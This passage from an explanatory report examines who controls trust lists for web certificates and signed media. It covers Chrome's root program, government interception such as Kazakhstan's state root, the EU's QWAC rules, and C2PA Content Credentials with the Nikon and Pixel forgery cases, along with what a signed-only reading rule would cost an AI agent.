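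The browser maker makes the final decision. Chrome's root program helps write the rules, monitors compliance, decides whether an authority has done enough and sets the penalty. Google's policy provides no outside appeal, and Mozilla hears appeals itself. Other browsers still trusted Chunghwa, but this helped it little because Chrome accounted for about 65% of browser use worldwide.

An appeal would be dangerous in an emergency, such as when Chrome had to block eMudhra's keys within hours, because an attacker could keep using false certificates while the parties argued. This objection is much weaker when a browser maker announces a removal two to five months ahead and keeps accepting existing certificates. In those cases, an outside reviewer would have had time to examine the evidence before the cut-off date.

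### Two roots per authority

Google also uses its control of the list to change how well-run authorities operate. From 15 September 2027, Chrome will accept no more than two active website roots from each authority, with temporary exceptions at Google's discretion. Authorities with more than two were to submit a plan by 15 June 2026, naming the two they would keep and a date for phasing out each of the others. An authority that already has two can add a root only by replacing an old one.

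Google made the rule without a Forum vote, because every additional root is another key that someone could steal or misuse. The rule affects all of an authority's customers. On 12 November 2026, DigiCert began issuing its website certificates from the two roots it plans to keep. The change covers GeoTrust, Thawte and RapidSSL, the brands DigiCert bought from Symantec. Most customers don't have to do anything, but those whose software recognises only the old roots have to update it.

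A related Chrome rule affects systems that don't use a browser. The rule is meant to restrict the roots on Chrome's list to serving websites, so authorities are removing a field that lets one server use its website certificate to prove its identity to another. DigiCert will remove it on 1 March 2027 and is advising customers who need it to move to a separate certificate system. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, reported on Mozilla Bugzilla that it had found seven intermediates that broke Chrome's rule. None had ever issued a website certificate. Firmaprofesional kept using the affected services because its customers relied on them for other purposes.

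## What governments can do with certificate authorities

Certificate authorities and browser makers have to obey the law wherever they operate. A government can use this to make an authority vouch for an impostor or stop serving certain customers, or to make browser makers accept an authority they didn't choose.

### Ordering a false certificate

In a compelled-certificate attack, a government orders an authority in its own country to issue a certificate for someone else's website. Soghoian and Stamm, in *Certified Lies* (2011), imagine an American executive who reads Gmail over a hotel's internet connection in Finland. The Finnish government can't give orders to Google, or to the American authority that issued Gmail's certificate. But it could do the following:

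1. It orders a Finnish authority on the browsers' lists to issue a certificate for Gmail's address without checking who is asking.
2. It places equipment on the hotel's network that answers the executive's laptop in Google's name and presents this certificate.
3. The equipment passes the traffic on to the real Gmail, and the government reads it on the way.

The executive's browser shows no warning, because any listed authority can vouch for any address. Soghoian and Stamm expect that an agency would prefer to demand an intermediate certificate, which would let it make as many false certificates as it liked without the authority's further help or knowledge. An agency would have less reason to use an authority that the state runs itself, because anyone with a copy of the false certificate could prove the state's involvement.

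Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this. They found sales material from Packet Forensics, an American company, for a small interception device. The company told government customers that they could load a key obtained "potentially by court order" or generate "look-alike" keys. This suggests that the company expected demand, but not that any authority had complied. It is unclear whether an order compelling an authority to help would be lawful in the United States. Surveillance laws there require many kinds of companies to assist, but this order would require a certificate authority, whose purpose is to verify identities, to certify a false one.

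Soghoian and Stamm's remedy was a Firefox add-on that warned users if a site's new certificate came from an authority in a different country. It would have flagged the Finnish certificate, but not a Gmail certificate that an American authority issued on the US government's orders.

Public logs have since made the attack riskier, because a compelled certificate would normally have to appear in them to work in the main browsers. Many tools that AI agents could use to fetch pages would still accept an unlogged certificate. A government could also order log operators to issue false receipts. The United States is best placed to do this, because three American companies, Google, Cloudflare and DigiCert, run many of the logs. But a single copy of the certificate could expose both the log operators and the authority.

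### Kazakhstan's state root

Kazakhstan's government had no certificate authority on the browsers' lists. In 2015 it announced a "national security certificate", a state root that residents would have to install on their devices. It also applied unsuccessfully to join Mozilla's list. It dropped the plan but revived it in July 2019, when internet providers began telling customers to install the root. The providers then intercepted some connections to sites such as Google, Facebook and Twitter, replacing each site's certificate with one signed under the state root. People who had installed the root saw nothing unusual, while others got certificate warnings.

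Public logs didn't protect users, because Chrome didn't require receipts for roots that users had added themselves. The government suspended the interception in early August 2019 and called it a test. Two weeks later, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the root in their browsers, even for people who had installed it. The government tried again with a new root in December 2020, and browser makers blocked that one too.

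When the browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's root, they overrode a setting that users had changed themselves. They don't do this when an employer installs a root to monitor its staff. An employee can usually use another device for private matters, but Kazakhstan's residents had little choice. The block was effective because so many of them used foreign browsers. It would be much less effective in a country where the government can make people use a domestic browser.

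### Russian websites after February 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions barred companies from dealing with many Russian banks and other organisations. Azevedo and colleagues describe a mass revocation of Russian certificates that followed, but they rely on a press report and give no count. Akiwate and colleagues report that DigiCert largely left the Russian market. A government can have this effect without naming any website, because each certificate authority works out for itself whom it may still serve. A cautious authority may also drop customers whom the sanctions don't cover.

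In March 2022, Russia's government began offering certificates from a new state authority. Yandex, a Russian technology company, accepted the authority's root certificate in its browser, but the major Western browser makers never did. A bank that switched to the state authority could therefore serve only customers who changed browsers or installed the root certificate by hand.

Browser makers had a good security reason to refuse, since whoever controlled the root could have intercepted connections as Kazakhstan had. They could have accepted the root only for addresses ending in .ru. That would have protected foreign websites, but not Russian ones, including those of independent news organisations.

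Most Russian websites found another foreign authority instead. In May 2023, the seven largest global authorities served 99.7% of the popular sites in Russia, the highest share in any of the 150 countries that Akiwate and colleagues studied. Russian sites relied especially on Let's Encrypt and GlobalSign. If those two also had to stop serving Russia, many more sites would be left with only the state authority.

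### How much countries depend on foreign authorities

Azevedo and colleagues examined about 232,000 domains that were popular with Chrome users in February 2025. Authorities based in the United States had issued 77.8% of the certificates for domains in the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and 75.9% of those for domains in the EU. Authorities in a domain's own country had issued far fewer:

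| Domains from | Certificates from authorities in the same country |
|---|---|
| Poland | 33.5% |
| China | 23.2% |
| France | 21.1% |
| Netherlands | 7.2% |
| Brazil | 3.5% |
| India | 2.3% |
| Russia | 0.24% |
| South Africa | 0.02% |

Many countries have no domestic alternative to foreign certificate authorities. Akiwate and colleagues found websites using a domestic authority in only 24 of the 150 countries they studied. In Poland, only 19% of popular sites used one, probably because the count included foreign sites. The Polish authority Asseco also served 19% of popular sites in Iran, and Akiwate and colleagues suggest that those sites may have been avoiding American authorities.

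The Chinese and Russian figures in the table are the least certain. Chrome's data include few Chinese websites, and people who visit Russian sites with state certificates have a reason to use another browser. Azevedo and colleagues also failed to retrieve certificates from 9% of the BRICS domains. They took each authority's country from the website's certificate, which doesn't show who owns the authority. GlobalSign counts as Belgian, for example, but its parent company is Japanese.

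These shares show how many websites a government could affect by ordering its certificate authorities to withdraw, but not how often any government has done so. They are also a poor guide to the risk of impersonation. Using a Polish certificate authority makes a Polish newspaper safer from American sanctions but does not protect it from false certificates.

### The dispute over Article 45

The EU has tried to give its own certificate authorities a guaranteed place in browsers. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the person or organisation behind a website. Only issuers that a national supervisor has approved can provide one, and each member state publishes a trusted list of them.

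Few websites adopted QWACs, according to *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025). Browsers were also showing less about who ran a website. By 2020 the major browsers had dropped the green address bar and similar signs for Extended Validation certificates, after disputed studies found that these signs did little for users. In June 2021, the European Commission proposed a new Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise QWACs and display the names in them.

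Supporters argued that people should be able to see which company they are dealing with, and a free domain-validated certificate doesn't show this. Public supervisors would oversee the issuers, who would be legally liable for their mistakes. Supporters also objected to a few browser companies setting the rules for the whole web with no regulator above them.

Mozilla warned in 2021 that forcing browsers to support QWACs would damage website security. The dispute grew in 2023, when a draft leaked from closed negotiations and more than 500 scientists signed an open letter against it. Critics feared that browsers would have to accept every member state's approved authorities for securing connections, not just for displaying website owners' names. Any EU government could then have ordered one of its authorities to issue a false certificate for any website, and browser makers might have been unable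 to remove that authority.

The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the text ambiguous and argued that browser makers' requirements were stricter in some respects. For example, browser makers require audits every year, while EU rules require them only every two years. Some supporters dismissed the critics' warnings as disinformation. Dikshit and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from both sides and concluded that many of the claimed risks and benefits would depend on how the EU and browser makers put the law into practice.

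### What the final law requires

The European Union's revised *eIDAS Regulation* came into force on 20 May 2024 (eco, 2024). It requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the names they contain in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt for their first five years in the browser business. According to the regulation's introduction, this duty leaves browser makers free to secure connections and verify web addresses as they think best.

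A browser maker may act against particular QWACs only if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the website and the issuer in writing. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

If Google loses confidence in a European authority because of repeated rule-breaking, as it did with Hungary's Netlock, it can still remove the authority from Chrome's own list. But rule-breaking without a breach may not justify ignoring the authority's QWACs, so Chrome might have to show names certified by an issuer that Google no longer trusts to secure connections.

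The browser makers' freedom over security appears in the introduction and not in Article 45, so a court may have to decide how far it extends. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) repeats the assurance, again in its introduction. It also sets the technical standards for QWACs, and the standards apply from 6 January 2027.

### How browsers are applying it

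The standard for browsers allows two arrangements. A site can use a QWAC as its ordinary certificate, in which case the issuer must be on both the browser's list and a national one. Or it can keep its ordinary certificate and add a separate QWAC, whose issuer needs to be only on a national list. Mozilla's source code for Firefox checks for both:

1. Firefox opens the connection using the site's ordinary certificate, which has to pass the browser's usual checks.
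2. It looks for a file called a binding, in which the site lists the hashes of its ordinary certificates. The site signs this file with the key that belongs to its separate QWAC.
3. It checks that the QWAC is valid for this web address and leads to an authority that the EU recognises.
4. It checks the signature on the binding, and that the list includes the certificate from step 1.
5. If any of this fails, or there is no binding, it checks whether the ordinary certificate is itself a QWAC.

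If Firefox finds no valid QWAC, it still opens the page but doesn't show a certified name. A false QWAC of the separate kind can't secure a connection to an impostor, but it could make Firefox display a bank's name on a scammer's own web address, so the quality of the national lists still matters.

Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support for QWACs from Firefox 153. Mozilla enabled this support by default on desktop but not on Android phones. Google has built the EU's trusted lists into Chrome to check QWAC issuers, and Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* describes them as "needed for eIDAS 2.0 compliance".

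Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, wanted the law to go further and asked the Commission to specify that QWAC issuers don't have to be on browser makers' lists. The Commission did not include this in its final text.

### Company lists and government lists

Browser makers could reject the Kazakh and Russian roots because no law that bound them required them to trust those roots. The same freedom let Google drop Chunghwa Telecom with little explanation and no outside appeal. If public law governs the list of trusted certificate authorities, it can give those authorities a supervisor and a court to appeal to, and give voters some influence over the rules. But such a list is only as trustworthy as the government that controls it, and a government like Kazakhstan's could pass a law modelled on the EU's.

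Governments have some power even over the companies' lists. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla are all based in the United States, so a single American law or sanctions order could bind all four.

The EU's compromise eases the problem by using browser makers' lists to determine which authorities can secure a connection and governments' lists to determine which can certify a name. This works because a page without a certified name still opens. If an AI developer set up a provenance gate that rejected such pages, the governments' lists would also determine what the AI could read.

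## Who decides which signed photos, videos and documents count

C2PA, the industry coalition behind Content Credentials, maintains the main list of recognised signers for photographs, videos and documents. It certifies products, such as cameras and editing programs, so a photographer can get a recognised signature only by using a certified product.

### What a Content Credential contains

Suppose the local newspaper's photographer takes a picture of brown water running from a school tap. If the camera supports Content Credentials, it writes a signed record called a manifest and normally stores it in the image file. The coalition's technical standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, divides a manifest into three parts:

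- **Assertions** are statements about the file. One contains a hash of the image. Others may give the camera model, the time and place, any edits, and whether an AI tool played a part.
- **The claim** lists the assertions and names the product that wrote the manifest.
- **The signature** covers the claim. The product makes it with a signing key of its own.

If the newspaper crops the picture, its editing program writes a new manifest that refers to the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". A reader's software then checks the published file:

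1. It hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the newest manifest.
2. It checks the assertions against the claim, and the signature on the claim.
3. It follows the product's certificate up to an authority on its trust list.
4. It looks for a time stamp, which a separate authority signs when the product makes the manifest. As Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains, this lets software accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired.

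The software needs the data from the original picture to check the camera's own manifest fully. Without that data, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, it can confirm only that the editing program checked the original at the time.

These signatures name the camera and the editing program, but not the photographer or the newspaper. People and organisations can add a second signature under a standard from another group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) describes two versions. An organisation such as a newspaper signs with its own certificate. For an individual, a company such as Adobe checks the person's social media accounts, website or identity document and signs on their behalf.

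The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove its credentials. It treats a credential as evidence but draws no conclusion from a missing one. An invisible watermark can help software find a lost credential in an online repository, but only if the product added the watermark.

For now, most viewers see credentials as optional background information. In September 2026, Google Messages began showing them to Android users who open a picture's information page (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*).

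### Who runs the programme

C2PA's steering committee has final authority over the Conformance Program, which approves products and certificate authorities. A task force runs the program day to day. In September 2024, the committee's members were Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic (C2PA, 2024). The BBC was the only news organisation among the eleven. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* names Sony as a co-chair.

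Several of these companies make products that need the programme's approval. Google's Sherif Hanna co-chaired the task force when the programme started, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Hanna also co-wrote the post announcing that Google's Pixel Camera app had achieved the programme's highest security rating (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). The programme had no independent assessor who could have settled whether Google got easy treatment, and Hanna's involvement doesn't show that it did.

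### How a product gets its certificate

A company that makes a camera or an editing program has to go through roughly six steps:

1. It fills in a form expressing interest.
2. It signs a legal agreement with C2PA, which includes procedures for mediation and disputes.
3. It describes the product's security, including how the product creates and stores signing keys and what prevents someone from misusing them.
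4. The programme's staff assess the application and raise any questions.
5. C2PA adds the product to a public list and gives the company a letter confirming approval.
6. The company takes the letter to a certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. The authority checks that the company legally exists and that the certificate is for the approved product, then issues it.

The last two steps come from *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide by SSL.com, one of the listed authorities. Descriptions of the programme differ on whether the legal agreement comes before or after the assessment.

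The assessment relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. Shortly before the programme launched in June 2025, Scott Perry, who helped design it, said that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to Trust over IP's summary of his talk, *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). He expected independent assessment to come later. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues still found, in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, that certification rested largely on self-reporting and that nobody examined how a product worked or read its source code. Web authorities, by contrast, must pass an outside audit every year.

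The programme has two assurance levels, of which Level 1 is the more flexible. Level 2 requires a product to keep its signing keys in protected hardware and, when it requests a certificate, to supply fresh evidence that it is secure. Perry and Scouten's slides from November 2025 included a plan for four levels, but in August 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* still listed two.

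Each certificate records its level, so an AI developer could accept only photos signed at Level 2. When Lynch and Hanna wrote their post in September 2025, a phone app could reach that level only on Android, so this rule would have excluded every photo from an iPhone app.

The blogger Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on C2PA's trust list. The number of authorities may be smaller, because one authority can have several certificates. Some of these authorities, such as DigiCert, also issue certificates for websites. DigiCert (2025) describes itself as one of the first on the list.

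The price of a certificate need not be a serious obstacle. C2PA charges no licence fee for its standard, and each certificate authority sets its own prices. SSL.com offers one free Level 1 certificate, valid for a year, and 10,000 free time stamps a year. But C2PA has planned to charge for the programme itself, and a small software developer could spend much more on the paperwork and security engineering than on the certificate.

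Photographers may have to pay as well. Sony charges $24.99 a year for the licence that lets a supported camera sign its pictures, and the licence doesn't cover video. A newspaper with ten such cameras would pay about $250 a year, whereas a website certificate from Let's Encrypt is free.

### The move from the interim list

Before the programme opened, C2PA used what it calls an "internally maintained & unofficial list". This interim list determined which signers appeared as known on Verify, a public website for checking credentials. The official list, like the browser makers' root programs, has a published policy that authorities must follow.

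C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Products can keep using their old certificates until these expire, and a file signed while its certificate was valid still counts as valid under the old rules. Other software can choose to accept such files, but it must then distinguish them from files signed under the official list. The same old photograph can therefore appear as trusted in one program and unrecognised in another.

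A viewer who checks a file from an unlisted signer can still see the picture. In an example from C2PA, Verify shows a message that the credential "was issued by an unknown source". This warning is mild and doesn't mean the signature is false. In early 2026, Verify was still using the interim list, so files from a newly approved product could have triggered the same warning if the product's authority appeared only on the official list.

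Under C2PA's rules, software that checks credentials must recognise the official list but may add other signers. An AI developer could add a local newspaper's certificate after checking it directly. But somebody would have to do this for every publisher outside the list, and a developer might well decide that the official list is enough.

### A separate list of news publishers

The official list can help an AI agent tell which product signed a photograph, but not whether the photograph came from a real newspaper. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a separate list for that purpose with Project Origin, a group that helped found C2PA. That list names eight publishers: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian news agency NTB and Ireland's RTÉ.

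To join IPTC's scheme, a publisher fills in a form and obtains an organisational certificate that meets C2PA's requirements. Truepic issued the first certificates, GlobalSign now issues them too, and IPTC accepts certificates from other authorities. IPTC confirms the publisher's identity but doesn't judge its editorial position. It presents the scheme as protection for "established news organisations", but its public description doesn't define "established".

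Six of the eight are public broadcasters and two are news agencies, all in Europe or Canada. More publishers are joining, and a publisher's absence from the list is usually not evidence about its honesty. But if an AI developer counted only news from listed publishers as genuine, it would exclude nearly all the world's newspapers.

The developer would have several lists to choose from, each of which answers a different question:

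| List | What it contains | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA trust list | Authorities that may certify products | C2PA's Conformance Program |
| Time-stamping list | Authorities that may certify time-stamping services | C2PA |
| Conforming products list | Approved cameras, programs and checking tools | C2PA's Conformance Program |
| Interim list | Signers from before the programme; frozen | C2PA |
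| Verified News Publishers List | Eight named publishers | IPTC, with Project Origin |

Governments have begun to sign media too. On 6 October 2026, the British government announced that it would trial Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says readers can use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to check whether something came from an official government channel. Readers who use Inspect will see the government's signature as Adobe's software presents it, and Inspect has already given a misleading answer about a camera whose certificate the manufacturer had withdrawn.

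### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. The service was mainly for media organisations and others whose work needs to be highly trustworthy. Within weeks, a user named Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces its notice, in which the company promised an update once it had fixed the problem. The suspension stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows that this allowed Horshack to have a Nikon camera's valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug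 flying a plane.

Nikon then emailed its customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirms the decision. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025.

Revocation was the right response, but it also hurt honest users. A news photographer who had signed genuine pictures in those few weeks had used one of the revoked certificates, and nothing in the signatures would distinguish those pictures from forgeries.

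The revocation also didn't work everywhere. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera, Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Both tools could behave this way and still meet C2PA's rules, which make checking for revocation optional. C2PA made these checks optional to protect privacy, since online checks can reveal what a person is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that software could download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, much as browsers do with their blocklists, but C2PA's standard forbids this.

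Their study found other faults in how C2PA handles dates. An attacker could replace a picture's time stamp without breaking the signature, and checking tools would display the new date. Some genuine files had become impossible to verify, partly because certificates had expired. The same image file from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

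Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of its standard, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest.

### A synthetic picture with a Pixel signature

Google's Pixel 10 was a harder test, because its camera app signs every photo it takes and had reached Level 2. The phone stores its signing keys in protected hardware. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) argues that pictures from cameras and phones can't be verified with high confidence without such hardware.

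On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image that Verify identified as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) also linked to a video that YouTube had wrongly labelled as captured with a camera. The signing key had stayed inside the protected hardware, but the hardware had signed material that didn't come from the camera.

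Besides keeping the key secret, a phone has to make sure that only genuine pictures reach the part that signs them. Buchanan argues that updates can't fully achieve this on Android phones already in use. Deceiving one phone is much easier than breaking into a certificate authority, though an intruder at an authority could do far more damage.

Buchanan had reported the weaknesses at least 90 days earlier. On the day of publication, the video lost its "captured with a camera" label, which Buchanan assumed Google had removed by hand. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a reply. C2PA says in its FAQs that faking a credential is infeasible because it would mean breaking modern cryptography, but the Nikon and Pixel forgeries did not require that.

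C2PA could remove a faulty product from its list, as browser makers remove certificate authorities from theirs. Removing a product as common as the Pixel would cast doubt on a huge number of genuine photographs. Blocking individual phones would do less harm, but Google designed its certificates so that nobody can link one picture to another or to the person who took it. This protects photographers, but it probably also makes other forgeries from the same phone harder to find.

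Even a genuine Pixel photo may contain false details. C2PA lets products leave some data outside the signature so that people can remove private information later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photo, and an approved tool showed the false location without a warning. An AI agent trying to find the source of the brown water could get the town wrong even though the photo passed every check.

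### Laws on marking AI output

Recent laws give companies a strong reason to adopt these systems, but most of these laws concern AI-generated media. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark the images, audio, video and text it produces so that software can detect that they are AI-generated. A business that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

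The Act doesn't require Content Credentials by name. A voluntary code of practice lets companies show that they comply, and its drafts called for signed metadata together with an invisible watermark. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) says Anthropic decided to watermark its models' writing because of these rules. Publishers face lighter demands. In *Drupal and C2PA*, a web developer's guide, Pagano (2026) interprets the Act as requiring a visible label, with a signature as additional evidence.

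California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. Amendments that the state passed in 2025 go further:

- From 2027, large online platforms must show users the origin data in a file if it follows a widely adopted standard, and must not knowingly remove it.
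- From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let owners record such data in what they capture, with the setting on by default where this is technically feasible.

The 2028 rule comes closest to a duty to sign authentic material, but it applies to manufacturers, and owners can turn signing off. Neither California nor the EU requires newspapers to sign their genuine photographs or AI systems to reject unsigned ones.

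A mark on AI output and a signature on a photograph support opposite conclusions. If every AI company marked its output reliably, an unmarked picture would probably be genuine, whereas if every camera signed its pictures, an unsigned one would be suspect. Neither is close to true at present, so a picture with no mark and no signature could be genuine or AI-generated.

Attackers can also use the marks to discredit genuine pictures, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone could use an AI tool to make a tiny change to the photograph of the school tap and then circulate the version labelled as AI-edited. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where a picture has been edited, so that viewers can see how little has changed. They also want public tools to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to specialists.

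Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues that AI systems that help decide matters such as insurance claims and drone strikes should work from images whose authenticity can be verified. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells this technology. The argument is reasonable for an insurer that faces many convincing fake photos of damage, and Ibrahim concedes that authentication is no "silver bullet" and will take time to spread. Until it does, the insurer would need another way to handle claims from honest customers whose phones don't sign their pictures. Fortune (2025) raised a similar concern, that pictures from people who choose not to use credentials might look less trustworthy.

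## What happens to small and anonymous sources

Most honest publishers and photographers don't sign their work yet, so an AI system that accepted only signed material would miss much accurate information. Whether this improves as signing spreads depends on why people don't sign. A free certificate helps a developer who is short of money, but not a factory worker who would lose her job if her employer learned that she had filmed unsafe machinery.

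### Why honest sources don't sign

Let's Encrypt gives certificates away, so cost is no longer much of a problem for websites. It is a bigger problem for makers of software that signs media. Leo Grove, who runs the certificate authority SSL.com, worries in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that C2PA's conformance programme could leave out the small teams behind much of the new signing software. SSL.com offers a free certificate, but it helps these teams only after their product has passed the programme.

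The free offer may also be too small for a popular app, because all of the app's users would share one yearly allowance of time stamps. Grove promises 10,000 a year, but SSL.com's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, gives the limit as 2,500, which is enough for about seven photographs a day.

C2PA (2024) assessed the harm its own standard could do, and expects it to disadvantage people with older phones or with cheap internet packages that open only certain websites. It also expects developers to neglect languages that bring in little money. WITNESS (2025), a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, adds that the standard doesn't work with tools that give users access to the underlying system, presumably because those users could sign whatever they liked.

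The file format can also be an obstacle. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum review by Kaye and Dixon (2025), notes that a plain text file can't hold an embedded credential. It also mentions a camera maker that planned to offer signing on certain cameras only to selected media outlets.

A source may also be excluded because it isn't a registered organisation. IPTC, which runs the list of verified news publishers, asks applicants to name a registered legal entity. Parents who test a school's water and publish the results probably don't have one. IPTC wanted to limit the number of eligible organisations during the first phase, so it set requirements that its credential policy calls "potentially restrictive" (IPTC, 2024). That is a sensible way to start a new scheme, but an AI developer who adopted the list would be using a temporary limit on IPTC's workload to decide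 which sources count as news.

Some sources are in places that certificate authorities won't serve, as happened to many Russian organisations when sanctions took effect in 2022. Content Credentials may reduce this problem for photographers, because the manufacturer gets the certificate and the photographer only has to buy the camera. A local company making its own signing app would still need an authority willing to issue it a certificate.

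Finally, some people who have all the necessary equipment would still be unwise to sign, because a signature could lead an employer, a government or a criminal gang to them. Lower prices and better phones won't remove this risk.

### What a signed-only rule would discard

Suppose an AI agent has access to 1,000 pages about water quality, of which 900 are accurate and 100 are false. Publishers have signed 180 of the accurate pages (20%) and 5 of the false ones (5%). If the agent trusted only signed pages, it would lose the other 720 accurate pages.

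If the agent reads everything, 90% of what it reads is accurate. If it accepts only signed pages, it reads 185, of which 180 (97.3%) are accurate. But it also discards 815 pages, of which 720 (88.3%) are accurate, only slightly below the rate for the whole collection.

Excluding unsigned pages is a good tradeoff for some questions. If 30 signed pages give the safe limit for lead in drinking water, the agent doesn't need another 100 unsigned ones. But when the only page about lead at a particular school is unsigned, the agent can't tell parents anything about the lead there.

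This trade-off also depends on dishonest publishers rarely signing their pages. If they signed 20% of the false pages instead of 5%, the agent would accept 180 accurate pages and 20 false ones. Accuracy would be back at 90%, so the agent would have given up four-fifths of its reading without becoming more accurate. A scammer has little reason to sign while few readers check signatures, but would have a strong one if AI systems refused unsigned pages.

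A missing signature tells the agent very little in this example. It is true of 95% of the false pages, but also of 80% of the accurate ones. Learning that a page is unsigned raises the chance that it is false from 10% to just 11.7%. The evidence becomes stronger only as more honest publishers sign. The table keeps the share of false pages with a signature at 5%:

| Share of accurate pages that are signed | Accuracy of signed pages | Accurate pages discarded | Accuracy of unsigned pages |
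|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 720 | 88.3% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 450 | 82.6% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 180 | 65.5% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 45 | 32.1% |

An unsigned page is more likely to be accurate than false until publishers sign about 89% of the accurate pages.

Sources vary widely around these averages. An unsigned picture with a newspaper's logo is suspicious if the newspaper signs every photograph it publishes, but a missing signature is not evidence against a picture from a villager whose phone can't sign anything. An agent that knew each source's usual practice could make better use of a missing signature than one that applied the same rule to everybody.

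Accuracy figures also don't show whose pages the agent rejects. Suppose small publishers wrote 300 of the 900 accurate pages in the collection and signed only 6 of them (2%). They would have written a third of the accurate pages but only 3% of those the agent accepted. The agent's accuracy would still look excellent, even though almost everything it accepted would come from large organisations.

C2PA's assessment warns of an "implied falsehood" around media without credentials, and of a two-tier system in which audiences distrust smaller publishers that can't provide them. It rates both risks high on all five of its measures, including likelihood and the effect on vulnerable groups. A C2PA task force based these ratings on expert judgement, in an internal process that drew on consultations by WITNESS, so they don't show how often the harm occurs.

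WITNESS argues that nobody should automatically discredit material without verifiable origins. The way software displays credentials may work against that advice. Under C2PA guidance that the World Privacy Forum reviewed, viewers could see an edit signed by an unrecognised party labelled "invalid". An election researcher who had used Content Credentials on an observation mission thought that warnings about an "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust.

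### What a credential can reveal

C2PA leaves names out of its core standard to keep it "maximally privacy-preserving", and leaves them to optional extensions for groups that understand the risks. Earlier versions of the standard covered "identified humans", but C2PA removed them in January 2024. CAWG, the group responsible for the optional second signature for people and organisations, formed a month later.

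Between October 2023 and June 2025, Kaye and Dixon examined how this arrangement affects privacy, identity and trust. They studied the technical standards, followed public discussions among developers and interviewed people who had worked with C2PA. They did not assess the conformance programme, which opened as they were finishing.

A file can reveal who made it even without a name. Its credential can hold the latitude, longitude and altitude where someone took a picture, the time, the camera and lens models, and a depth map of the scene. If the maker adds a name through CAWG's extension, the file may also point to a professional credential or a digital wallet.

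The World Privacy Forum review focuses on gaps in C2PA's existing safeguards. C2PA tells developers to explain what their products collect and to get the creator's consent, but it can't make them do so. It lets people remove some information from a credential, such as a location, but not the record of actions such as cropping. The credential still shows that information was removed, and usually what type. C2PA concedes that removed information may still be accessible in some cases.

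WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* goes further into how someone could exploit these gaps, using seven invented scenarios involving people such as journalists, filmmakers and human rights workers. WITNESS launched the report in Geneva in July 2026, with a separate paper on the technical research behind it, according to the group's *Trustworthy by Design*.

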